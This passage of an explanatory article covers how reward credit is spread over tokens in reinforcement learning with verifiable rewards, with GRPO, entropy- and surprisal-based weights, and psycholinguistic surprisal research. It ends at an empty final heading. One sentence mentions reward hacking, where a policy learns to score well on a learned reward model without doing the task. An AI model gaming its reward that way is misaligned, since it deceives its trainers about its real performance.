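# Which tokens get reinforced when reward credit follows the base model's uncertainty

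## How does one reward at the end reach every word of a model's reasoning?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes a solution, and the program assigns a reward based on whether the final answer is correct. A solution may run to thousands of words while the reward is a single number, so the training algorithm needs a rule for dividing the credit among the words. The simplest rule gives every word the same amount. In 2025 and 2026, many researchers tried rules that give more credit to words at which the model was uncertain, because those look like the points where the solution could have gone another way. Such a rule might strengthen the decisions that lead to right answers, but it might also strengthen phrasings that merely appear alongside them. Telling these effects apart requires some knowledge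 of how training updates the model.

### Tokens, the base model and the policy

A language model handles text in tokens, each of them a word or a piece of a word. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, gives the example of "un", "believ" and "able"; Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give "learn" and "-ing". The list of possible tokens stays the same throughout training. For Llama 3, a model from Meta, it has about 128,000 entries. Given any stretch of text, the model computes for every entry the probability that it comes next. To write, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole solution y to a problem x is therefore a product with one factor per token:

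π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The model learns these probabilities in pre-training, when developers adjust its parameters so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next in a large collection of documents. Llama 3's collection held more than 15 trillion tokens.

The base model is the model before reinforcement learning begins. The model being trained is called the policy, the field's word for a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Here the actions are tokens. The policy starts out identical to the base model and becomes different as training changes its parameters.

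### From a right answer to an advantage

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024). Previously, a second model trained on human preferences scored each response. RLVR replaces that model with a verification function, which gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used such rewards on a large scale, checking mathematical answers against a known result and running programs on test cases. It avoided learned scoring models for reasoning problems because, in long training runs, a policy tends to learn to score well without doing the task.

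*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) describes the recipe that most such methods share: sample several solutions to the same problem, mark each one right or wrong, and update the policy with a weighted gradient. The text that the model writes on its way to an answer is a reasoning trace. The common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each trace against the others in its group. The score is the advantage:

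Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two of four traces are right and two are wrong, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each right trace gets (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and each wrong trace gets −1.

The exact figures depend on the convention used for the standard deviation, and *OR Else* (2026) notes that there is more than one. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four gives advantages of about ±0.87. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, gives ±0.5. The mix of right and wrong traces in the group matters more. With one right trace in four, the right one gets +1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58 each, so a rare success gets a larger advantage than a common one. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every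 reward equals the mean and the group contributes nothing.

### Uniform credit

The policy gradient turns advantages into changes of the parameters. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, derives it in a few steps. Training aims to raise the expected reward, which is the sum over all possible traces of π(y | x) times the reward of y. The gradient of that sum, meaning the direction of change that raises it fastest, contains the term ∇π(y | x), and by the chain rule this equals π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y | x). Because the factor π(y | x) is back in front, an average over traces sampled from the policy is enough to estimate the gradient. The logarithm turns the product over tokens into a sum. With the advantage standing in for the raw reward, each sampled trace contributes

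g = A · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Each term in the sum is the direction that makes one token more likely given the text before it. The policy moves along that direction when the advantage is positive and against it when the advantage is negative. Using the advantage instead of the raw reward doesn't change the average direction, because ∇ log π averages to zero over the tokens the policy might draw at a position. Adding a constant to every reward therefore has no effect on the average update, though it adds noise.

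The advantage A is outside the sum, so every token in a trace gets the same credit, whether it belongs to the decisive step or is the "so" before it. This is called uniform credit. In the four-trace example, every token of a right trace gets +1, including those in a blunder that a later line repaired, and every token of a wrong trace gets −1, including those in correct algebra before the slip. Pala, Toh and Poria (2026) criticize uniform credit in *GRAIL* because a filler word or flawed step that happens to precede a right answer gets the same update as the inference that produced the answer.

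Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm from which GRPO descends, partly addresses this problem by training a second model to predict the eventual reward from each position, so each token gets its own advantage. GRPO drops that model, which saves memory and avoids the difficulty of training it well.

Long traces make the problem worse. DeepSeek sampled 16 traces per question, each up to 32,768 tokens long at first and up to 65,536 later. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, gives typical trace lengths of about 500 tokens for school arithmetic and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. By the end of July 2026, Zhang had counted 56 methods that assign credit more selectively, both for reasoning and for models that act over many turns.

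The standard form of GRPO divides each trace's sum by its length, so tokens within a trace get equal weight, but that weight depends on the trace's length. With the same advantage, a token in a 500-token trace gets 40 times the weight of a token in a 20,000-token trace. Variants such as Dr. GRPO divide by a constant instead.

### A weight for each token

The change that turns uniform credit into any other kind is a single factor inside the sum:

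g = A · Σₜ wₜ · ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The token's credit weight is wₜ, and setting every wₜ to 1 gives the uniform rule. Lafuente-Mercado (2026), in *ARCA*, requires the weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1 within each trace, so that changing them redistributes credit among tokens without changing the total. Uniform credit is then 1/T for a trace of T tokens. Like Pala and colleagues, Lafuente-Mercado treats the weights as constants when computing the gradient, even though they come from the model being trained. Otherwise the optimiser could raise its objective by manipulating the weights.

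The weights can come from many sources. Pala and colleagues derive theirs from how sensitive the final answer is to each token. The more popular source is the model's own uncertainty, which takes almost no extra computation because the model has already calculated the probabilities. This uncertainty is measured in two ways that are easy to confuse.

Entropy describes a position in the text. It measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are, whichever token the model then draws:

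Hₜ = −Σᵥ pₜ(v) · log pₜ(v), where v runs over all tokens on the list

Surprisal describes the token that was actually drawn:

sₜ = −log pₜ(yₜ)

The two are close relatives, as entropy is the average surprisal over all the tokens that the model might draw at that position. But a single draw can land far from the average. Suppose only two tokens are possible at some position. With natural logarithms the numbers are these:

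| Probabilities of the two tokens | Entropy | Surprisal of the likelier token | Surprisal of the other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The bottom row shows a confident position, with less than a tenth of the even split's entropy. One time in a hundred, it still produces a token with a surprisal of 4.61, far higher than that of any token from the even split. A rule that follows entropy skips this position whichever token is drawn, while a rule that follows surprisal gives almost no weight to the common token and a very large weight to the rare one.

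*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured entropy over more than a million tokens that the model Qwen3-8B wrote on competition problems. More than half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672. The paper calls that top fifth forking tokens, because the trace could have gone several ways there. Of the three positions in the table, only the even split is a fork by this threshold.

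### Whose uncertainty, and what to do with it

Both measures are computed from a model's probabilities. Most methods use the current policy. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026), for instance, defines surprisal relative to the policy in training. The alternative is to use a frozen copy of the base model, π₀, which gives the token's base surprisal, −log π₀(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

A weight based on the current policy's surprisal and one based on the base model's surprisal differ once training has changed a token's probability. Suppose the base model gives a token probability 0.1 in some context and training raises this to 0.6. The token's surprisal under the policy falls from 2.30 to 0.51, and a weight based on it shrinks accordingly. Its surprisal under the base model stays at 2.30 however common the token becomes, so a weight based on that keeps favouring tokens that were unusual at the outset.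 Because pre-training lowers the average surprisal of ordinary text, "unusual" here roughly means unlike what the pre-training documents would lead one to expect. Lafuente-Mercado also considers the gap between the two surprisals, |log π − log π₀|, which is 1.79 here and measures how far training has already moved the token's probability.

In practice the two models may agree on much. Wang and colleagues took traces from a fully trained model and compared which positions fell in the top fifth by entropy under that model and under its base model. The two sets overlapped by 86.67%. This figure compares positions, not the tokens drawn there, so it doesn't show how closely the two models' surprisals agree. Lafuente-Mercado gives a reason to expect agreement under low-rank adaptation, a common setting in which the base model's parameters stay frozen and training learns only a small correction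 to them. To a first approximation, the correction hardly changes the pattern of surprisal along a trace, so the pattern mostly reflects the base model's uncertainty even when the formula uses the current policy.

Whichever signal they choose, researchers can put it to work in several ways:

- Keep only the top tokens. Wang and colleagues rank tokens by entropy, train on the highest 20% and discard the gradient of the rest, which amounts to weights of 1 and 0.
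- Multiply the advantage. Lafuente-Mercado tests weights proportional to surprisal. If a trace had just four tokens, with probabilities 0.99, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.1, the last would take 93% of the credit, against 25% under the uniform rule. *Delightful Policy Gradient* uses the product of advantage and surprisal to scale each term up or down.
- Add a bonus. The algorithm adds a term that grows with uncertainty, either to each token's advantage or to the training objective as a whole. A positive multiplier can never change the sign of an advantage, but a bonus can: a token with advantage −0.2 and a bonus of 0.3 ends up with a push in its favour.

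Three other parts of the usual algorithm limit or distort these updates. Clipping cancels a token's update once the token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the direction of the advantage. The KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions, discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference model. The reference is often the base model, though DeepSeek replaced its reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. Training is on-policy when the traces come from the current policy, but most systems sample some traces from a slightly older version to save time.

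### What the checker cannot see

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, shows why the rule for dividing credit matters. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for placing its reasoning between prescribed tags, but not for how the reasoning was worded. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) reports that the model's accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also reports that during training the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in passages where the model went back over its work.

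Within one group, luck can reinforce a word. If "wait" appears once in each of the two right traces of the earlier example and once in one of the wrong ones, and the traces are equally long, its pushes add up to +1 + 1 − 1 = +1. A credit weight of 3 on the word makes that +3. Over many groups, uniform credit should average this luck out. If "wait" and the alternative tokens lead to right answers equally often, each gets its own push when the policy samples it, and on average none gains on the others. If the checker grades only the answer, how could training reinforce a way of writing?

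## What does surprisal measure, and what does it leave out?

If the credit a word gets depends on its surprisal, then what gets reinforced depends on what makes a word surprising. Psycholinguists have worked on that question since 2001. They use surprisal to predict how long a reader will spend on each word, and they know a good deal about what it captures and where its predictions fail.

### How much a word rules out

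Hale (2001), in *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*, proposed that a word is hard to read to the extent that it overturns expectations. A reader halfway through a sentence can analyse it in several ways, some likelier than others, and each new word rules some of them out. Hale measures the effort at a word by the share of probability that the word eliminates. If α is the total probability of all the analyses that still fit, the effort at word n is

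log(αₙ₋₁ / αₙ)

The inverse ratio, αₙ / αₙ₋₁, is the probability of word n given the words before it. The effort is therefore the word's surprisal.

Hale's main example is the garden-path sentence "the horse raced past the barn fell". Most readers take "raced" as the main verb and get stuck at "fell". The sentence is grammatical because "raced" can also mean "that was raced". Someone raced the horse past the barn, and the horse fell. Hale wrote a small grammar and took the probabilities of its main rules from 500 sentences of newspaper text, in which noun phrases with such a clause attached were about seven times rarer than plain ones like "the horse". Hale measures surprisal in bits, so it rises by 1 each time the probability halves. None of the first six words exceeds 1 bit. "Fell" rules out every analysis with "raced" as the main verb, and its surprisal is 5.9 bits, a probability of about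 1 in 60.

Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, reached the same quantity by another route. Levy treats understanding a sentence as holding a probability distribution over complete structures, each of which contains the full string of words plus, say, its grammar and meaning. Every word changes this distribution, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the size of the change:

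D = Σ P_new(T) · log( P_new(T) / P_old(T) ), where T runs over all structures

To see why D equals surprisal, suppose the next word has a probability of 0.1. Before it appears, the structures compatible with it have a total probability of 0.1. Once it appears, all other structures fall to zero and the compatible ones must sum to 1, so the probability of each rises tenfold. The logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability is therefore log 10 for every compatible structure. D is the average of these logarithms, so it is also log 10, which equals −log 0.1, the word's surprisal. The result holds as long as nothing outside the sentence changes the reader's expectations at the same moment.

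Surprisal measures the size of a belief update, but a large update isn't necessarily important, because the beliefs include beliefs about wording. Levy's structures contain the words themselves, so learning that a writer chose "begin" over "start" counts as an update even if the meaning is the same.

Levy also points out that surprisal is a "causal bottleneck". Grammar, meaning and everything else that shapes a reader's expectations can affect the predicted difficulty only through the probability of the word. Two models that give the same word probabilities therefore make the same predictions, even if they work differently inside. This lets psycholinguists test the theory without settling which grammar people have in their heads. The bottleneck is less convenient for assigning credit, because a word with a probability of 0.1 has the same surprisal whether it is part of an unusual construction,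 states an unexpected fact or is a rare synonym.

### The evidence from reading times

Surprisal theory predicts that a drop in a word's probability from complete certainty to 1 in 100 adds as much reading time as a drop from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. If readers instead guessed each word in advance and lost a fixed amount of time when they guessed wrong, average reading time would fall in a straight line as probability rose, and the second drop would add very little time.

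Asking people to guess the next word can't establish how reading time depends on a word's probability. More than 90% of people continue "The children went outside to" with "play", but a word that nobody offers could have a probability of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. In *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic*, Smith and Levy (2013) instead took probabilities from a statistical language model and compared them with two large sets of reading times. In one set, 35 people read passages of American English totaling 449 sentences, pressing a button to reveal each word. Smith and Levy fitted a curve flexible enough to take any of the proposed shapes, and it was logarithmic from nearly certain words to one-in-a-million words.

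They also suggest that this may be because people process a word in fragments, such as "can-" and then "-dy", and the time each fragment takes depends on how predictable it is. The fragments' times add up while their probabilities multiply, and a logarithm turns products into sums.

Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, repeated the test on six datasets with more than 2.2 million data points, using five language models. If the effect were linear, all words below a probability of about 2% would take roughly the same time to read. They found no such plateau, and a logarithmic curve fitted best. Brothers and Kuperberg had reported a linear effect in 2021, in a large study using carefully controlled sentences. FORRT's *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic*, an entry in an online atlas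 of replications, lists one attempt to repeat that result, a 2026 eye-movement study by Buggy and colleagues that found a logarithmic effect instead. The logarithmic relationship therefore looks solid for ordinary text.

### Where surprisal and effort come apart

Garden-path sentences are the best-known problem for the theory that surprisal explains reading difficulty. Language models give higher surprisal to the word that exposes the wrong reading, but far too little to explain how much people slow down. In a large 2024 comparison by Huang and colleagues, surprisal predicted only a tenth to a thirtieth of the slowdown. The theory may be incomplete because people do extra work to rebuild a sentence they have misread, or it may be right and the models' probabilities may differ from those of human readers.

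Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, tried to defend the theory with the second explanation. They further trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, so that its surprisal would match the time people spent on garden-path sentences. The sentences came in pairs, one ambiguous and one not, covering three kinds of ambiguity, and between 220 and 440 people had read each one. The test sentences used different ambiguous verbs and critical words from the training sentences. Before this training, the smallest GPT-2 captured 7%, 19% and 15% of the human slowdown for the three kinds. Afterwards it captured 73%, 83% and 73%, and it also predicted reading times on ordinary text better.

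To check whether a flexible enough model could learn any pattern of reading times, Yoshida and colleagues tried the same method on a difficulty that most researchers attribute to memory. People are slower at "attacked" in "the reporter that the senator attacked" than in "the reporter that attacked the senator", apparently because they must recall "the reporter" from further back. Even the best of the three GPT-2 models captured only 22% of this effect, and for most combinations of model and text collection, the predictions of ordinary reading times got worse. The method therefore can't fit everything, but Yoshida and colleagues concede that if researchers may train a model however they like, surprisal theory may become impossible to refute.

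This defense of surprisal is of little use for credit weights. It shows that *some* set of probabilities fits human effort on garden-path sentences, but the weights come from a model that was not trained on reading times. Such models give far too little surprisal to the words that make readers rework the sentence most.

Surprisal doesn't necessarily track human reading effort more closely when the model is better at predicting text. Shain and colleagues found that the smallest GPT-2 predicted reading times substantially better than GPT-3, which has over 1,000 times as many parameters and predicts text better. *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics* (Hopton, Re and colleagues, 2026) mentions an explanation from earlier work that large models are better than people at predicting when a rare word will appear, so the word is less surprising to them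 than to a reader. Researchers who train reasoning models generally use models much larger than the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Surprisal from these larger models measures how predictable a word was for the model, and is a weaker guide to how much effort a person would need to process it.

The effects of word frequency and surprisal are also hard to separate, because common words are quicker to read and tend to have lower surprisal. *OneStop*, an eye-tracking dataset with 360 participants, shows effects of surprisal, frequency and word length on reading times. Hopton and colleagues found across eleven languages that frequency, which ignores context, was a better predictor than surprisal of how long readers looked at a word.

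Hopton and colleagues compare "salt" and "coriander" as continuations of "The soup was seasoned with". The surprisal of "coriander" is 5.6 higher than that of "salt". When surprisal is calculated from a standard frequency list, which ignores the context, it is already 5.5 higher. On these figures, almost the whole difference is due to "coriander" being a rarer word. Hopton and colleagues warn that the comparison depends on where the frequencies come from. When they estimated frequencies from the language model itself, the frequency gap grew to 11.9, which would mean that the context raises the probability of "coriander" more than that of "salt".

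Hale had found the same effect earlier. When he used a larger grammar that included every rule in the newspaper sample, the garden path in "the banker told about the buy-back resigned" still appeared at "resigned", which had a surprisal of 12.9 bits. But "banker" and "buy-back" had about 11.9 bits each, because the larger vocabulary made any particular noun improbable. "Resigned" changes the reading of the whole sentence, yet its surprisal was only about 1 bit higher than that of an uncommon noun.

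### What is surprising in ordinary text

Position matters as well. Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2025), in *The Harmonic Structure of Information Contours*, measured surprisal in English, Spanish, German, Dutch, Basque and Brazilian Portuguese texts. In all six languages it dropped just before a boundary and jumped just after it. The boundaries were those of paragraphs, sentences and elementary discourse units, which are the smallest pieces of text that make a point of their own and are often clauses. The German averages were these:

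| Boundary | Last token before it | First token after it |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 1.47 | 7.75 |
| Sentence | 1.07 | 7.06 |
| Elementary discourse unit | 1.30 | 6.39 |

Tsipidi and colleagues suspect that this happens partly because a new unit often introduces a topic or person that is hard to predict from the earlier text. A credit weight proportional to surprisal would give the first token of a German sentence, on average, more than six times as much credit as the last token of the previous sentence. The ratio may differ in reasoning traces, which are a different kind of text. But revision markers such as "wait" usually open a sentence, so part of their surprisal may come from their position.

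Surprisal seems to have little to do with how important something is in a text. Lin and Zeldes (2026), in *Expect the Unexpected?*, studied about 70,000 mentions of people, things and ideas in 16 kinds of English text. They had five summaries of each text and treated something as more central if more of the summaries mentioned it. Central things were more surprising than peripheral ones by about a tenth of a standard deviation, an influence they call "almost negligible". Even the direction is doubtful, because their regression, which accounts for the length and position of each mention, gives centrality a negative coefficient, meaning slightly *lower* surprisal.

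A second experiment gave a much clearer result. Lin and Zeldes put the name of one thing in front of every sentence of a text and measured how predictable the sentences became. In an article about discrimination, for example, they compared the prompt "Discrimination:" with the prompt "Psychologists:". After peripheral prompts, the surprisal of the sentences stayed near the average for the text. After the most central ones, it was about a third of a standard deviation lower, and almost half a standard deviation lower when they cut each prompt down to its main noun. Central things differed from peripheral ones in their effect on the rest of the text, but hardly in their own surprisal.

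In a mathematical argument, too, a token's surprisal doesn't show how much it affects the answer. Suppose a trace reaches "x² = 9" in a problem that needs the negative root, and continues with "so x = 3". The "3" may have almost no surprisal, yet it makes the answer wrong. If the next line opens with "ergo" where nearly every other text has "so", that word has high surprisal but doesn't affect the answer.

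### The move and its wording

It is possible to separate the two kinds of surprise, at least on paper. Smith and Levy discuss a pair of sentences that shows how. One is "After the show, a performer who had really impressed the audience bowed". The other has "a performer bowed who had really impressed the audience". People read "who" faster in the first, although nobody asked to continue either sentence ever guesses it. In both places "who" can appear only if a relative clause begins there, so the chain rule of probability splits its probability into two factors:

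P(who) = P(relative clause) · P(who, given a relative clause)

The second factor is the chance of "who" rather than, say, "that", and it is presumably about the same in both sentences. The difference in reading time must then come from the first factor, because relative clauses are rarer after the verb.

The same split works for reasoning traces. Call what the trace does next, such as continuing or rechecking an earlier step, the move. If each token can express only one move, then

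P(token) = P(move) · P(token, given the move)

and, taking negative logarithms, the token's surprisal is the surprisal of the move plus the surprisal of the wording.

Here is an invented example. At some point in a solution, the model continues with probability 0.8 and rechecks with probability 0.2. It has four equally likely ways to open each move: "So", "Then", "Thus" and "Next" for continuing, and "Wait", "Hmm", "Actually" and "Hold" for rechecking. Each of the first four tokens has a probability of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, and each of the others 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. In nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, the surprisals are these:

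| Token | Surprisal of the move | Surprisal of the wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "So" | 0.22 | 1.39 | 1.61 |
| "Wait" | 1.61 | 1.39 | 3.00 |

Entropy is the average surprisal, so it splits the same way. The move contributes 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.50 nats and the wording contributes 1.39, for a total of 1.89. About 73% of the uncertainty at this position is about wording, and the rest is about which move to make.

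This affects which positions count as forks. Wang and colleagues define forking tokens as the top fifth by entropy, which put their threshold at 0.672, and the position in the example is well above it. If the model were certain to continue rather than recheck, and only had to choose among the four openings, the entropy would still be 1.39 and the position would still count as a fork. If the model had just one fixed opening for each move, the entropy would be 0.50 and the position would fall below the threshold, even though the choice between continuing and rechecking would be as open as before.

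Surprisal can mislead in a similar way. Suppose the model opens 1% of its continuations with "Ergo". The token's probability is then 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, and its surprisal is 4.83, well above the 3.00 of "Wait". A weight based on surprisal would give more credit to "Ergo", an unusual word for carrying on, than to "Wait", which marks the decision to go back and check.

In real traces, a token such as "But" can open either move, and "Hold on" takes two tokens. Psycholinguists have a smaller version of this problem, because the words and letters that readers see often don't match the tokens that models use. *On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics* (Giulianelli, DuSell and colleagues, 2024) recommends adding up the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell the same text. Measuring the uncertainty about a move would require adding up the probabilities of all the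 texts that make the same move, which is much harder because someone or something has to judge which texts those are.

For short answers there are ways around this. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, describes the problem as "surface form competition". A model may spread the probability of one answer over several spellings, such as "Paris" and "PARIS", so the most likely string is not always the most likely answer. Katz has the model answer on a numerical scale, such as 1 to 5, and computes the entropy over those numbers. Because the format is fixed, little of the remaining uncertainty is about wording, and the entropy tended to be higher for items that really were ambiguous.

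Semantic entropy is a more general method that handles free text. Researchers sample several continuations, use a second model to group those that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy over the groups. In the invented example, a perfect grouping would leave 0.50 nats, the uncertainty about the move alone. Sampling ten continuations at every position of a 10,000-token trace requires 100,000 continuations, whereas token entropy takes almost no compute.

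## Which words in a reasoning trace is the model uncertain about?

Most of what researchers know about uncertainty in real reasoning traces comes from token entropy. This measure combines uncertainty about the next reasoning step with uncertainty about how to word it, but it still shows where in a trace the model is uncertain and which words appear there.

### Half the tokens are nearly certain

Wang and colleagues found that just over half of the tokens they measured in Qwen3-8B's traces had an entropy below 0.01. If only two tokens were possible, the likelier one would have a probability of about 99.9% at that entropy, so the model was nearly certain of the next token at half of all positions. The fifth of tokens with the highest entropy started at 0.672, which is almost the entropy of a coin toss.

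*Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 45.9 million tokens from three Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning traces. The 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy.

A high cutoff favours positions with many options. Entropy over k options can't exceed log k, so a choice between two tokens has an entropy of at most 0.69, and it passes the 0.672 cutoff only if the less likely token has a probability of at least about 40%. A position with ten equally likely synonyms has an entropy of 2.30, well above the cutoff.

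### Connectives at the top of the list

Wang and colleagues measured the model's uncertainty about each token by averaging the entropy over all its occurrences. They ignored tokens that occurred 100 times or fewer, then listed the 100 with the highest averages and the 100 with the lowest. The high-entropy list has many connectives, such as "wait", "however", "unless", "thus", "since" and "because", and words that introduce assumptions or definitions, such as "suppose", "assume", "given" and "define". The low-entropy list consists mostly of word endings, bits of program code and parts of formulas.

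Other researchers have found similar results. *HTPO* (2026) repeats the analysis with 16 responses to each of 500 questions, and its list of high-uncertainty words includes "however", "unless", "hence" and "therefore". *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) finds high uncertainty at "since", "therefore" and "thus", and low uncertainty at suffixes, code and formula parts.

Some of the agreement, however, comes from how researchers compiled the lists. *Mitigating Overthinking* kept only complete English words, which excludes line breaks, symbols and word fragments. *ARES* (2025) counts a token as high-entropy only if it belongs to a fixed vocabulary of words that a GPT model judged relevant to reasoning. *Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues) chose its words in advance, including "because", "however", "first" and "suggest", and found that they had a higher average entropy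 than other tokens in responses from Qwen2.5-Base. This shows that connectives tend to be uncertain, but formulas and line breaks could still make up most of the uncertain tokens.

Cheng and colleagues also found that sentences with words such as "verify" or "check" had a higher average entropy than other sentences. So did the sentences least like the base model's output. To find these, they converted every sentence from the trained model into a vector that represents its meaning, measured its distance from the five nearest sentences in the base model's output, and took the most distant 10%. Their example is a step that changes the method by turning a system of logarithmic equations into a linear one, so high entropy seems to accompany some unusual mathematical ideas as well as connectives.

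### Changing the temperature at forking tokens

Wang and colleagues tested whether the choices at uncertain positions matter, which a word list can't show, by varying the sampling temperature. The software divides the model's raw scores by this number before converting them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities, and one below 1 favours the most likely token more strongly. They used one temperature at positions with an entropy above 0.672 and another everywhere else, then varied one while keeping the other at 1.

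Lowering the temperature at forking tokens reduced the average AIME score much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it moderately at forking tokens improved the score, whereas raising it elsewhere could make the model write nonsense. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model performs better when sampling is more random at forking tokens than at other tokens.

Part of this result is arithmetic. Suppose the model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001. A temperature of 2 raises the second to about 0.03. If 5,000 positions in a 10,000-token trace have this split, the expected number of unlikely tokens rises from 5 to about 150, and many of those would be wrong digits or broken words. Lowering the temperature at the same positions changes almost nothing, because the model already picks the likelier token nearly every time. An even split between two tokens stays even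 at any temperature.

Scores fell when the temperature at forking tokens was lowered and rose when it was raised slightly, which the arithmetic doesn't explain. Variety at some of these positions evidently helps. But the experiment changed the temperature at all of them at once, including any where the model was only choosing between synonyms, so a small share of the forking tokens could account for the whole effect.

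### Uncertain positions and improbable words

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) report a different pattern in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*. In traces from the first step of training Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO, they compared the highest-entropy 1% of tokens with the lowest-probability 1%. Common terms such as "sqrt" and "times" and formatting symbols such as line breaks dominated the high-entropy set. The low-probability set often included "But", "Wait", "Perhaps" and "Alternatively", although it also contained line breaks and other stray formatting.

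| Source | Model | Selection | Typical tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, a finished reasoning model | Highest average entropy per token type | "wait", "however", "thus", "suppose" |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base, first step of training | Single occurrences, top 1% by entropy | "sqrt", "times", line breaks |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base, first step of training | Single occurrences, lowest 1% by probability | "But", "Wait", "Perhaps", line breaks |

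The two high-entropy lists differ partly because averaging over a token type hides occasional high values. Suppose "therefore" occurs 200 times, always with an entropy of 1.5, while "sqrt" occurs 20,000 times, with an entropy of 0.05 in 19,000 cases and 3.0 in the other 1,000. The average for "sqrt" is about 0.20, so "therefore" ranks far above it. But a cutoff of 2.5 applied to single occurrences selects 1,000 occurrences of "sqrt" and none of "therefore".

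The cutoff also affects which words count as uncertain. Positions in the top 1% by entropy must have many plausible continuations. An entropy of 3, for example, requires at least 20. The start of a formula or a new line may offer that many, but a choice among a few connectives doesn't.

These differences in counting probably do not explain everything. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) also selects single occurrences, taking the top 5% by entropy within each trace. The words it selects most often are still transition words such as "wait", "check" and "hold", rather than mathematical terms. Its traces come from finished reasoning models, whereas Huang and colleagues studied a base model that had barely begun reinforcement learning.

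The probability of "wait" also depends on the model. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of various words right after a blank line in traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained on R1's traces. "Wait" averaged 15.40% in traces that reached the right answer and 25.75% in those that didn't. In the correct traces, no other word in their published list for this model was above about 5%. A weight based on this model's surprisal would therefore give "Wait" at the start of a paragraph much less credit than a weight based on a model that rarely writes it.

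Huang and colleagues regard "sqrt" and "times" as having little to do with exploration. This may be wrong for "sqrt", since taking a square root instead of factoring can be a real decision about how to solve the problem. Models usually write formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language, where "\times" and "\cdot" both mean multiplication, so choosing between them is only a matter of notation. Some improbable words aren't promising either, and Huang and colleagues found words such as "cost" and "fine" at low probabilities in mathematical traces where they made no sense. Among candidate tokens with probabilities below 0.1, these stray words had a lower average probability than "wait" and "perhaps" throughout training, but the two groups overlapped.

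### How closely the two measures agree

Entropy and token probability are related across a whole trace, even if their extremes look different. In *Which Tokens Matter?*, Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that the median probability of the chosen token fell steadily as entropy rose in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They also ranked the tokens within each question by both measures, for this model and Qwen2.5-3B, and found a consistent negative correlation.

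Some correlation between entropy and surprisal is inevitable, because entropy is the average surprisal at a position. The correlation is also weak evidence about the extremes, because so many tokens are nearly certain by both measures that the difference between them and the rest is enough to produce a clear relationship.

To describe the remaining disagreement, Lv and colleagues define the Relative Surprisal Index:

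RSI = 1 − surprisal / entropy

The index is 0 when the chosen token is as surprising as the average for its position, positive when the token is more predictable than that, and negative when it is less predictable. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the more likely token has an index of 0.68 and the other has −6.1. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the values are 0.82 and about −81. If the two tokens are equally likely, both have an index of 0, even though the entropy is at its highest. Most tokens in Lv and colleagues' traces have an index close to 1.

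A strongly negative index marks an improbable token at a position where the model was otherwise confident, but it doesn't show whether the token is useful, like a timely "Wait", or out of place, like a stray "cost".

### Right and wrong answers

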